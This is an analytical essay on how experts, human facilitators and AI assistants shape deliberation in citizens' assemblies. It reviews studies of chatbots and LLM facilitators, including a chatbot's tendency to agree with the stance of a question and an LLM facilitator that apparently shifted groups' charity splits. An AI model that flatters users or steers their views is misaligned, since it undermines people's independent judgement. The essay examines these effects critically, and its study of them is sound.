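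The questions put to experts are also selected. A small group discussing assisted dying may have time to submit only two, and may drop one member's worry about her disabled son in favour of a more general question. Large assemblies produce more questions than experts can answer, and Chwalisz and colleagues suggest that AI could filter them down to a manageable number. They class this as a use that supports members' reasoning, since members still think of the questions themselves. But software that merges similar questions can easily drop an awkward one that only one person asked. Publishing the discarded questions would let members object to their removal.

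### When expert influence becomes undue

In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Jens Newig reviews 92 empirical studies of mini-publics. He finds substantial evidence that experts influence what members discuss and recommend, but he doesn't regard this as a problem in itself. He names five mechanisms of influence: experts frame the problem, help set the agenda, and know more than the people questioning them; members defer to their authority; and facilitators affect how expert knowledge reaches the group.

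These mechanisms are strongest when time is short, when the subject is highly technical, and when organisers choose the experts secretly or from a narrow range. The studies consistently show that members who had plenty of time, competing experts, protection for their independence and neutral facilitators reinterpreted what experts told them and reached their own judgement.

The review seems to be publicly available only as a conference abstract, which doesn't include the number of studies behind each mechanism or condition, or an explanation of how Newig distinguished undue from ordinary influence. If a reviewer classes influence as undue partly because the organisers chose a narrow set of experts, the association between narrow selection and undue influence follows from the definition and is not a finding.

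Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, which spent two weekends on climate change, illustrates several of these mechanisms. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* traces what became of the experts' testimony, using their papers and presentations, session videos and twelve interviews. The witnesses put forward about 60 policy options. Members adopted 13 recommendations, each with at least 80% support, and all reflected something an expert had proposed. Options were more likely to be adopted if a witness argued for them forcefully or if several witnesses raised them. In 2020, Muradova and colleagues found a similar result for the same assembly.

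The organisers had asked the witnesses to act as "honest brokers" who would set out a range of options, but some became advocates. A respected economist pressed for carbon taxes, and a transport expert argued strongly for investment in public transport. The six-person Expert Advisory Group, which helped to choose the witnesses, was supposed to give only technical help with the ballot paper, but one of its members told the researchers that the group had raised most of the recommendations on it.

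Members invited some of the experts' influence. One recalled asking them, "Please tell us what recommendations we need to make". Experts spoke from a podium while citizens sat at round tables, and the Chair introduced the speakers by their senior posts, which probably encouraged such deference. In the question sessions, most citizens asked for clarification, and few challenged a claim or offered an alternative.

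The match between testimony and recommendations is weaker evidence of the experts' influence than it seems, because with 60 options, almost any sensible recommendation would resemble one of them. Members also backed a tax on agricultural emissions, which the Prime Minister rejected as soon as the report came out, so the experts were not simply delivering what the government wanted. The interviews are stronger evidence, because the people involved had no obvious reason to exaggerate the experts' role.

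More time might have helped, but the evidence from other climate assemblies is unclear. The French convention met for seven weekends, and experts still markedly influenced its results. The UK's climate assembly met for six weekends, and its small groups barely discussed the experts' information. The experts there sat and talked with members in small groups, which may have made the experts easier to question. *Democratising science?* describes Dutch dialogues on research priorities that went further, with climate researchers joining the citizens instead of presenting their work to them. However, an expert at the table can also dominate a conversation that nobody records.

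Another way to weaken deference is to have members write down their own thoughts before they hear one another's. Chwalisz and colleagues describe Cartographer, a Japanese tool that prompts each member after an expert's talk to say what she thinks and what she doesn't yet understand. Members at the table then review everyone's answers on a screen. One of the tool's developers, Shutaro Aoyama, warns that the order of the questions and the wording of the summaries also shape what people think. He calls the danger "ventriloquism with good UX", meaning that users may mistake the tool's neat account of their views for their own account.

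### Letting members choose the experts

According to *'Your voice has been heard'* (2025), the 175 members of the Dutch climate assembly of 2025 decided as far as possible what information they wanted and which experts and interest groups to talk to. An independent advisory board monitored the balance of these sources. Graham Smith, a British scholar of citizens' assemblies, told the members that no earlier assembly had had so much control over its own process.

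The phrase "as far as possible" left room for dispute. The economist Richard Tol, who was invited to testify in February, writes in *Burgerberaad of boerenbedrog* that some of the organisers clearly did not want him there. He did appear, in two one-hour conversations. Wynia's Week's *Het Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* makes the much graver allegations that officials turned down experts whom members had proposed, sidelined critical experts through organisational measures and used fact-checks to cast doubt on them.

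That article is a hostile opinion piece, and Tol's account supports only a small part of it. But the charge about fact-checks raises a real risk of steering, because an official could damage one side's witnesses with accurate corrections while leaving the other side's claims unchecked. A fair procedure would apply the same checks to every witness, publish the results together and give each witness a chance to reply.

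Letting members choose witnesses also has a practical limit in a large assembly. In its members' report, the Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat acknowledges that each person worked on only part of the whole. A member could therefore vote on a proposal without having heard the witnesses who informed it. People also can't ask for an expert on a problem they don't know exists. And a majority may leave out the witness that a few members most want to hear, though reserving some places for witnesses requested by a minority would help.

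Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, in *The Experts the People Want*, designed a survey experiment to test whether the wider public trusts the information more after reading that assembly members chose the experts. Higher trust would help an assembly politically, but it wouldn't show that the experts were well chosen.

### Balance on moral questions

Organisers usually seek balance by appointing advisers who disagree. The Institute for Government says these advisory groups aim for information that is as accurate, comprehensive and balanced as possible. On a factual question, accuracy and balance can conflict. Giving equal time to a speaker who denies that the climate is warming would make the programme more balanced but less accurate.

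On a moral question, accuracy gives organisers less guidance about how to divide the time between sides. Suppose most doctors in a country oppose assisted dying and most of the public supports it. The organisers could divide the time according to either group's opinion or give each side half. Each choice rests on an assumption about whose judgement matters, so none is neutral.

Dividing speakers into two sides may also leave out important arguments. A bishop, a disability campaigner and a hospice doctor might all oppose legalisation for very different reasons. If the programme gives opponents only one speaker, the choice of speaker determines which objection members hear at its best. Supporters have the same problem, since a case based on personal freedom leads to a different law from one based on relieving pain. Even the name is disputed. The English jury's organisers wrote of "assisted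 dying", while the campaigners who criticised them wrote of "assisted suicide".

EP Groningen reports that the psychologist Goda Perlaviciute, who sat on the Dutch assembly's scientific board, has proposed treating citizens as experts on their own values. This suggests a division of labour in which witnesses supply the facts and members make the value judgements. The rule is useful when a Chair has to stop a professor of medicine from telling members what a dignified death is. But witnesses often express facts and values in the same sentence. When a doctor says that sedation lets patients die "peacefully", she may be reporting what she sees at the bedside and also recommending it.

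Cross-examination can separate the two if members know what to ask. The Irish members could question their witnesses but mostly asked them to explain things. The lawyers who served as "Jury Friends" in England look more promising, though nobody has compared that jury with one that lacked such help. A more modest standard for the briefing book is that each camp should accept the account of its own case as fair. Opponents may be able to agree on that even if they can't agree on whether the whole book is balanced.

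### Three kinds of AI assistant

The Irish climate study also examined an online exercise in which 10,810 Dutch people compared ten policy options. The exercise presented the effects of each option as facts, for example that offshore wind creates jobs. The researchers warn that this can hide the choices experts made, because users see no one they could question. A chatbot's fluent replies can have the same effect.

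Organisers have the most control over an assistant limited to vetted documents. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages in the documents related to a question and an LLM writes an answer from them. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) proposed using it to let participants question the experts' material and see which source each answer came from. The German and Kirklees chatbots both worked from vetted documents. Members might also use an assistant that searches the web, or a chatbot on their own phones.

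| Assistant | Who can inspect it | How people might notice an error | How people might notice an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to vetted documents | Anyone, if the organisers publish the documents and instructions | Compare the answer with the passage it cites | Opposing specialists look for missing documents and arguments |
| Searches the web | Members can open the links, but only the supplier can see how the system ranks pages | Open the link and read the page | Repeat the question in other words or with another service |
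| Member's own chatbot | The member sees the answers, and the supplier can see the rest | The member becomes suspicious or mentions the answer to others | Almost nobody is in a position to |

Vetting the documents does not guarantee that the answers fit the question. At Kirklees, experts tested the chatbot beforehand and reported problems for the developers to fix. Even so, the muddled answer about Ravensthorpe stated that the chatbot had no specific information about the place, then listed general risks for the area. Some members were surprised to hear about flooding. The group soon began writing its own list of concerns, and flooding and failing crops both came up. The chatbot's general list had begun to determine the topics of a discussion about local experience.

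Spaiser and colleagues report that only one of the 15 members in the chatbot group ticked "Some responses were misleading" in the survey afterwards. People also tend to trust official-looking assistants. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas rated such a chatbot's information as trustworthy and unbiased. That trust may be deserved, but it makes people less likely to check the answers.

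A web-searching assistant can find a document that the organisers left out, which helps protect against a biased collection. It also brings in whatever the search service ranks highly. *The News with ChatGPT* examined 592,008 articles that GPT-4o's news search and Google News retrieved in eleven countries. GPT-4o's selection was significantly less relevant and more controversial than Google News's, though slightly less partisan. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested fact-checking chatbots designed to lean left or right. Their accuracy depended partly on which web sources each one was allowed to use, so it matters who picks an assistant's sources even when the assistant is called a fact-checker.

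Better models may reduce errors faster than they reduce omissions. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions from voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. Accuracy had improved, but the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

Private chatbots are the hardest source to check, and some members will use them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered American voters polled in May 2026 planned to get political information from chatbots. Two members who ask their own chatbots about the law in Belgium may get different answers, depending on the model, the wording of the question and what the system has stored about them. They may then argue as if they had been given the same information.

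### Chatbots compared with search

If members will look things up anyway, it matters whether a chatbot informs them better or worse than a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with true and false claims on four political topics. They then researched two of the topics with either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the claims again.

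Researching a topic made people better at telling true claims about it from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims grew by about 0.26 points more on the topics they had researched than on the others. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

The researchers conclude that the two tools raise knowledge equally, which goes further than their data allow. The plausible range for the difference runs from 0.09 points in favour of search to 0.13 points in favour of chatbots. To demonstrate equivalence, the whole range would have to fall within 0.05 points in either direction, the limit they had set in advance for a negligible difference. On these figures, people could still learn one and a half times as much from a chatbot as from searching, or about a third less.

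Using either tool for research also moved participants' political views in a progressive direction, by about the same amount. As with the Dallas weekend, the trial can't show whether the facts or the slant of the available sources caused the change.

A further trial, with 1,711 people, found no detectable difference when GPT-4o had instructions to persuade users or to agree with them. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average. This could explain why the result seems to conflict with the experiments in which dense factual claims moved people's opinions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* adds that the trials covered one country, one election and short sessions, and that newer models may behave differently.

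Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, tested a task closer to an assembly's work. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a debated statement, such as that more people should become vegetarian, and to explain their own position. Participants listed an average of 2.8 new arguments after using a chatbot and 2.6 after using a search engine. Their explanations scored almost the same with either tool for coherence and for considering more than one perspective. Chatbot users took about eight minutes, compared with five and a half for search engine users.

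Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's study was too small to detect small differences, and its participants were highly educated and had probably met most of the arguments before. They cite a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 people, in which LLM summaries left people with shallower knowledge than web searches did.

Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reported more favourable results from two other American tests. People who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety learned more than people with no help. The benefits were mostly similar to those of a Google search, though direct use of ChatGPT improved comprehension. *The News with ChatGPT* ran a survey experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. Those who received news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly after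 a conversation. An organiser who asks members only whether the chatbot taught them something would not detect this problem.

An assistant limited to good documents may do better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californian voters either the official guide to a 2024 ballot measure or a chatbot that drew only on that guide. Chatbot users answered in-depth questions 18% more accurately and 10% faster, but did no better on basic questions, whose answers were at the beginning of the guide. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

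A week later, participants took a similar quiz without either tool, and the two groups scored the same. Participants who had used the chatbot more during that week did better on the quiz, while those who had read the guide more wrote better explanations of how they meant to vote. Participants chose how much to use each tool, so the comparisons by usage don't show cause and effect. But they suggest that an assembly should keep its briefing book, since members have to explain their reasons as well as find facts.

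None of these trials compared a chatbot with a live witness, although an organiser with limited time may have to choose between them. The nearest evidence is from Kirklees, where members' understanding of climate solutions improved about equally with and without the chatbot. Both groups had a briefing and a discussion, which may have been enough to produce the improvement.

### Safeguards for AI answers

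Organisers could add several protections to an AI assistant, but researchers have barely tested them in mini-publics. The argument for each protection is based mainly on how errors and omissions arise.

A shared log of questions and answers is probably the most useful, because it lets people with different knowledge read the same answer. Opposing advisers could go through the log each evening and present corrections the next morning. They could also spot patterns that no single member would see, such as a chatbot mentioning coercion in every answer about Belgium and in none about Oregon. But a shared log reduces privacy, and a woman who wants to ask about her mother's last days may not do so if 150 people will read the question. Removing names helps, though in a small group others may still guess who asked.

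Putting the same question to several models can expose an error when their answers differ. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since models learn from overlapping text and may repeat the same mistake. If they all search the same collection, they will also share its gaps. Varying the sources may therefore matter more than varying the models. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* describes a trial that gives one group of students in Benin a separate fact-checking chatbot around the April 2026 presidential election. The trial may show whether people benefit from a second opinion.

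Showing sources lets members check what an AI's answer contains, but checking takes skill. Mowbray reports in *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* that an early version of ChatGPT often cited works that did not exist, but her example, the British government's Net Zero Strategy, is a real document from 2021. If a researcher can mistake a genuine source for an invented one, members will need help from a librarian or someone similar. Checking sources also doesn't reveal what an answer leaves out. Mowbray found that ChatGPT's briefings on assisted dying summarised the ethical and legal issues well but included no personal testimony, so a member could have checked every source without learning how a dying patient or a nurse sees the matter.

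Instructing an assistant to argue both sides guards against its tendency, which Mowbray also noticed, to agree with the stance of the question. Organisers can test for this by asking about the same issue from opposite sides, such as "Why is legalisation dangerous?" and "Why is prohibition cruel?", and comparing the facts in the answers. They should also compare the number and strength of the claims, because a two-sided answer can give six good reasons for one view and two weak ones for the other. Asking for both sides suits questions about what the law should be. For a question about how many patients died under a law last year, a number and its source are more useful than opposing arguments.

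A warning beforehand may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some people read a general warning before talking to a persuasive LLM. In one experiment, another group was also told the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the intervention gave some protection, which is more encouraging than the earlier results for labels that only disclosed AI use. To give the fuller warning, an organiser would first need to find out how the supplier had instructed the model.

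## How human facilitators influence a group

After hearing the witnesses, members return to their small groups, where the facilitator has much influence over how they handle the evidence. She can favour one view without stating an opinion.

### An hour at one table

A facilitator's opening question can influence a discussion even when everyone gets to speak, because later speakers tend to build on what came first. Suppose a group is discussing whether doctors should be allowed to give dying patients lethal drugs. If the facilitator opens by asking what worries people about the idea, the dangers come up first, and if she asks what it would mean for patients in pain, the benefits do.

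A facilitator also influences a group by choosing who speaks. When four people raise their hands, she can call on them in order, turn to someone who hasn't spoken, or pick the member who usually explains things well. If she asks one speaker to say more but only thanks the next, the first has time to develop a hunch into an argument and the second doesn't.

A facilitator can also change the meaning of what people say when she rephrases it. For example, a man says he doesn't want his daughter to have to decide for him, and the facilitator writes "autonomy" on the flipchart. He may have meant that families come under pressure, which could count against legalisation, but few people will correct a polite stranger.

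When a facilitator summarises, she may say that most of the table seems to agree, which makes it harder for anyone to disagree. She may also describe two people's firm opposition as "some concerns". She may close the topic just after a strong speech for one side, or leave only two minutes to discuss the doctors who would refuse to take part.

Facilitators have to do all of these things, and none of them looks improper. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) report that one of them saw moderators use cruder methods in 2009 at the council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help to set the city's budget. The moderators interrupted, shouted, and warned participants that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

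### Moderators with instructions to take sides

Spada and Vreeland had already run an experiment on what happens when moderators state a view. In the autumn of 2007, 107 students in Vreeland's politics course at Yale held binding votes on their own coursework. They voted first on whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, then on whether to take one final exam on the whole course or two exams that each covered half. They discussed each choice for 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six before voting by secret ballot.

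A graduate student moderated each group. In some groups, picked at random, the moderator read out three short statements in favour of one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote. These moderators also nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. In the other groups, the moderator read neutral lines. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for the long paper, compared with 37.5% when the moderator argued for it. When the moderator argued for the single exam, support for the more popular option, two exams, fell from 94% to 74%. Arguing for an option that was already popular had a smaller effect, 14 points for the short papers and 3 for the two exams, because few students were left to persuade.

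The 20-point effect on the long paper has a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 41 points, and even that is probably too narrow. Spada and Vreeland treated each student as a separate case because they had formed the groups at random. But students in the same discussion influence one another, and each script applied to a whole group, so the 107 votes are not fully independent. Even a slight tendency for groupmates to vote alike would widen the interval to include zero. An estimate that adjusts for students' initial preferences, 23 points, is more clearly above zero. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

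The moderators also gave reasons. In one script, the moderator pointed out that the professor would let students use the short paper as a draft of the long one, which is a good reason to prefer that option. The experiment can't separate the effect of such arguments from the effect of hearing the person in charge take a side. It also can't show what quieter methods, such as a slanted summary, would do, because the scripts didn't include any.

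Students may defer to graduate students more than assembly members would defer to a facilitator. But these students understood the question and cared about it, which usually makes people harder to persuade. Some of the moderators also complained that the script left them paralysed, whereas an assembly's facilitator has whole weekends and can choose her own words.

### Whether private views leak out

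Nobody seems to have repeated the Yale design in a real mini-public. Other researchers have studied whether groups move towards their facilitator's opinions when she isn't following a script to promote them.

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers drew the discussion leaders at random from a pool of officials and civil society figures. Spada and Vreeland report that differences between leaders explained more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers, and that opinions moved towards the leaders' preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, so the leaders could have adopted their groups' views. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, since the leaders would have to be both very influential and very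 easily influenced.

A later test in Tanzania found no such influence. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) reports a Deliberative Poll on natural gas with 383 people in 25 groups. The researchers randomly assigned facilitators to groups and told them to encourage people to speak but never to give their own opinions. Members gave their final views individually, by phone. When a facilitator's view was one unit more favourable to a policy, her group members' final views were only 0.02 units more favourable, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.07.

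Sandefur and colleagues also compared facilitators' views with two sets of written reports on the discussions, one by facilitators and one by independent note-takers. They state that they found no relationship, but one set leaned significantly away from the facilitators' views. Whichever group wrote that set may have been overcorrecting, though the paper's text and table attribute it to different groups.

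The Tanzanian result suggests that facilitators can keep their opinions out of a discussion under the right conditions. The study combined training, private answers and the absence of a group verdict, so we can't tell which of these mattered. The researchers also tested only whether facilitators moved participants towards the facilitators' own opinions, so they could have missed a facilitator quietly pushing the answer her employer wanted.

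### Discussion with and without a facilitator

The influence that comes with facilitating a group remains even when the group has no facilitator. In June 2019, researchers working with the city of Magdeburg, Germany, gave three small groups of citizens three hours each to discuss how to make the city centre more pedestrian-friendly. One group ran itself. Another had a facilitator who combined time to think alone, work in pairs and full discussion, and had members phone acquaintances who might see things differently.

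The remaining group used dynamic facilitation, in which members speak one at a time to the facilitator rather than to each other. The facilitator writes what she hears on one of four charts, for solutions, concerns, information and questions. The scores below are averages from a survey taken afterwards, apparently on a five-point scale.

| | Self-organised (5 people) | Mixed methods (7 people) | Dynamic facilitation (5 people) |
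|---|---|---|---|
| Time used | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 45 min |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Ready to join others in shaping the city | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Heard differing perspectives | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Learned new things | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Each style had only one tiny group, so the differences may come more from the people than the method. Members of the dynamic group may have reported more varied perspectives simply because they disagreed more to begin with. The researchers didn't survey opinions beforehand, so they couldn't compare how much each style changed people's opinions.

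Their video recordings are more informative. In the self-organised group, which had no facilitator, one man proposed a procedure at the start, nobody objected aloud, and he took 31% of the speaking time. He and another man agreed that a woman should do the writing because women have better handwriting. She then used the answer form to keep the group on topic and to tell the others how much detail to give. She and the first man were doing much of a facilitator's work, although they had no training and nobody had chosen them for it.

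The dynamic facilitator often responded to a complaint by asking for a solution. This suits a question about pavements, but in a discussion of assisted dying it would favour members who want a new law over those who think no safeguard could work.

The Finnish study *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* was a stronger test of facilitation because the researchers randomly assigned people to facilitated or free discussion. Only the free discussions made opinions more extreme. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) explains what facilitation involved for the team's 187 face-to-face participants.

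The rules told members to listen, give reasons and respect one another, and the moderator was supposed to step in only when the discussion stalled, lost focus or broke the rules. But Lindell and colleagues add that moderators of like-minded groups should encourage members to examine their own arguments and remember that outsiders disagree, perhaps with good reason. This advice is sensible, but it also pushes members towards more moderate views. The moderators may have protected members from group pressure or steered them towards moderation, and either would produce the same result.

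Spada and Vreeland raise a similar doubt about Deliberative Polls. Professional moderators are often trained in conflict resolution and want people to enjoy the event, so they may favour consensus without meaning to. Like-minded groups also don't always need a moderator to avoid extremes. In *Deliberation and polarization*, a 2026 laboratory experiment (not the review of 80 studies with the same main title), 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, and discussion moved even like-minded groups towards fairer splits.

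### The dispute over neutrality

Most researchers agree that a facilitator should be impartial, but they disagree about what that requires. A passive facilitator only keeps time and order, which gives her fewer chances to steer the group but also lets confident people keep dominating. Gani, in *Why facilitators are necessary to ensure high-quality public deliberation in citizens’ assemblies*, wants facilitators to make room for people whom discussions tend to exclude. She notes that men often spoke more than women in British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, even though its facilitators tried to include everyone. In all three Magdeburg groups, the two people who spoke least were women, whatever the facilitation style.

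An active facilitator has to decide whose views are missing, which means judging the subject as well as the people. Suppose a man in a wheelchair has said nothing during a discussion of assisted dying. If the facilitator asks him for the view of disabled people, she treats him as their spokesman, and she may wrongly expect him to oppose legalisation. If she doesn't ask him, the group may never discuss disability. She could raise the subject herself, but she would then be supplying arguments to the group.

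Active facilitation does not always change what people conclude. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues in which moderators gave no opinions. It found no robust difference in policy views between groups with active and passive moderators. Yet even a plainly fair rule can affect a vote. In some of the Yale groups, chosen at random, no one could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the discussion of papers, this rule raised the vote for the unpopular long paper by about 17 points, nearly as much as the moderators' advocacy did. It had no detectable effect in the discussion of exams, where the minority was smaller.

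If the first result is sound, the rule probably gave the minority a hearing they did not get in free discussion. An organiser who chooses to intervene less is therefore still influencing the result. A reasonable compromise is for the facilitator to invite whoever has spoken least to speak, without guessing what they think, and to raise missing arguments only from a list that both camps have accepted. Other people can then check both decisions. The compromise is imperfect because some members are silent by preference, and any list will leave out some arguments.

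### Training, scripts, rotation, recordings and feedback

The good result in Tanzania came with facilitator training, but the field has no common standard for such training. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* warns that facilitators may offer the methods they know, even when a new project has a completely different purpose from their past ones. Organisers should therefore ask what a method tends to encourage, such as agreement or solutions, before hiring someone who uses it.

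Scripting a facilitator's opening question and closing words lets opposing advisers inspect and correct them in advance. But a script can also be biased, as the Yale moderators show, and it can't specify how a facilitator will rephrase remarks she hasn't heard yet.

Moving facilitators between tables limits how long members spend with any one facilitator. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning facilitators at random, so that a lobby can't place a sympathetic one with a particular group. They also suggest pairing facilitators who hold opposing views when they have a stake in the outcome. Pairs cost more, and two people with strong opinions may debate each other while the members watch.

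Reviewers can compare a recording of the discussion with the facilitator's flipchart notes, which is probably the best way to check the facilitator's rephrasing and summaries. But ten tables produce ten hours of recordings for every hour of discussion, so reviewers could listen to a few passages from each table, plus any that a member complains about.

Feedback from members works best for conduct they can see. In Ostbelgien, complaints about a facilitator who was "too steering" led to his replacement. But at Yale, nobody objected in the anonymous evaluations, even though most students had a moderator who openly argued for one side of the question about papers. Spada and Vreeland suggest warning participants beforehand that moderators can influence them, since research on persuasion shows that a warning can make people more resistant. Their experiment didn't test such a warning, and one that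 is too strong could make members distrust a good facilitator.

### Comparing shifts across tables

Organisers can also check for steering by comparing how opinions change at different tables. Suppose 100 members draw lots for seats at ten tables of ten, each with its own facilitator, and rate their support for legalisation from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. If one table's average rating changes much more than the others, its facilitator may have steered the group.

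Even if all the facilitators behave identically, tables will differ because their members differ. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, about two-thirds of members move within 20 points of the average shift. The average shift of a ten-person table has a standard deviation of 20/√10, or 6.3 points. Among ten such tables, chance alone will typically put the highest and lowest averages about 19 points apart.

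Organisers can test one table by comparing it with the other nine. The standard error of that difference is 20 × √(1/10 + 1/90), or 6.7 points. If they suspected this facilitator before seeing the results, a difference of 1.96 standard errors, about 13 points, would be significant at the usual 5% level. If they search all ten tables for the odd one out, they have ten chances of a false alarm, so they need a stricter threshold of 2.81 standard errors, or about 19 points.

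Even these thresholds are too lenient, because people at the same table hear the same stories and their views shift together. If a tenth of the variation in shifts depends on which table people sat at, for reasons unrelated to the facilitator, all the thresholds rise by 38%.

| Comparison | Difference needed if members move independently | Difference needed if tablemates move together |
|---|---|---|
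| One facilitator, suspected in advance, against the other nine | 13 points | 18 points |
| Whichever of the ten stands out most | 19 points | 26 points |
| Five facilitators who favour legalisation against five who oppose it | 8 points | 11 points |

These thresholds are high. A facilitator who moved her table by 9.4 points, the average effect of a chatbot conversation in the large British study, would exceed the 19-point threshold only about one time in twelve. A normal-looking result is therefore weak evidence about any single facilitator. An extreme result is reason to listen to the recording, but not enough on its own to dismiss the facilitator.

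The comparison in the last row can detect smaller effects because it uses all 100 members to test one question. Organisers privately record the facilitators' own views before the event, much as the Tanzanian team did, and then check whether each table moved towards its facilitator's views. If tablemates move together, this could detect facilitators who each pull their table by five or six points. Rotating facilitators also helps. If each led seven freshly mixed tables, with a survey before and after each discussion, the 26-point threshold would fall to about 10, assuming the sessions were independent, but members would have to fill in 14 surveys.

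All these comparisons cannot detect an influence that every facilitator shares. If one agency trains all ten to ask for solutions, every table may drift towards a new law, and the remaining differences between tables will look like chance. To detect a shared influence, organisers would have to randomly assign some tables to facilitators who were trained differently.

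## AI systems as facilitators

An assembly that used the same AI facilitator at every table would expose all its members to the same influence, whereas human facilitators at least differ in their opinions and habits. But an AI facilitator is in some ways easier to inspect, because opposing advisers can read its written instructions in advance and researchers can test the same facilitator on hundreds of groups.

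### What the system reads and when it speaks

Researchers have mostly tested AI facilitators in text chats. At regular intervals, or whenever someone posts a message, software sends an LLM its standing instructions and the conversation so far. The LLM then determines whether to post a message and, if so, drafts one. When people meet in person, the software would first have to transcribe their speech, and a transcript leaves out tone and facial expressions.

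*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for the facilitators the team tested at Google DeepMind. At each check, the LLM filled in a form with its reasoning, whether it should speak, what it would say and how closely the members' proposals agreed. Under the instructions, it had to stay silent when unsure and let a few messages pass before speaking again.

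One version was a summariser that restated members' views, named shared themes and disagreements, and suggested next steps. It was instructed not to propose figures or add its own ideas.

The other version looked for six failures: low effort, drifting off topic, uneven participation, agreement without reasons, getting stuck between two options, and members explaining themselves without responding to each other. It had a remedy for each. If one member stayed quiet, for example, the facilitator was supposed to wait a little and then gently make room for them. It found no failure at 44% of its recorded checks, and its most common diagnosis was agreement without reasons.

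Even careful instructions can favour one side. The groups were dividing money between humanitarian and environmental charities, and the summariser's instructions included the sample sentence "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet". Nobody tested whether this example affected a decision, but advisers from both camps would probably have objected to it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI facilitator that decided whether to speak before it wrote a message. One LLM scored, from 0 to 100, how helpful each of three actions would be: summarizing, nudging a quiet member, or arguing against the group's emerging choice. If the highest score was above 70, a second LLM wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. The software discarded the message if someone had posted in the meantime, because the conversation might have moved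 on.

### The charity experiments

Parisi and colleagues ran two experiments with 879 participants in online groups of three. The groups helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget between three of the charities, discussed the split for five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. The more closely a group agreed, the more its choices counted in the final payout.

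The first experiment, with 204 participants, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all small, fast models from 2025. Each had only a brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second experiment, 675 participants did one round with the summariser, one with the failure-targeting version and one with no facilitator, in random order. Both facilitators ran on Gemini.

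| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summariser | Failure-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from members per discussion | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in members' number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

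Neither facilitator increased agreement significantly. There was little room for an increase, since at least half the groups reached complete agreement in their round without a facilitator. The payout rule also gave every group a reason to agree.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. When they explained their choice, 141 praised the summariser's recaps and 134 praised the other version's questions. Across both versions, 196 mentioned inclusion. The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", because members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator than without one.

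Some of the inclusion may have been real, because a count of messages can't show whether the others paid more attention to a quiet member's point. But participants' ratings straight after each round show no increase in feeling heard. The sense of inclusion appeared only when people looked back and explained their preference, and the researchers suspect that some of that preference came from novelty.

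Participants' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a facilitator. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words in five minutes, while the three human participants together wrote about 100. Participants preferred GPT-5 mini and the almost equally wordy Gemini to Claude Haiku, which wrote less than half as much and left them slightly more room to talk.

### How repeating a proposal can steer

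The facilitators did affect where some of the money went. The share that groups gave to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the failure-targeting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser.

Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it involved nine charities and two facilitators, so a few differences could have arisen by chance. The reported p-values are below 0.001, which is low enough to be convincing even with that many comparisons. But the researchers don't say whether their test counted people or groups, and counting people would overstate the certainty because groupmates usually ended up agreeing. They also seem to have compared only the final splits, so differences in what members wanted beforehand may explain part of the gap. Some steering seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

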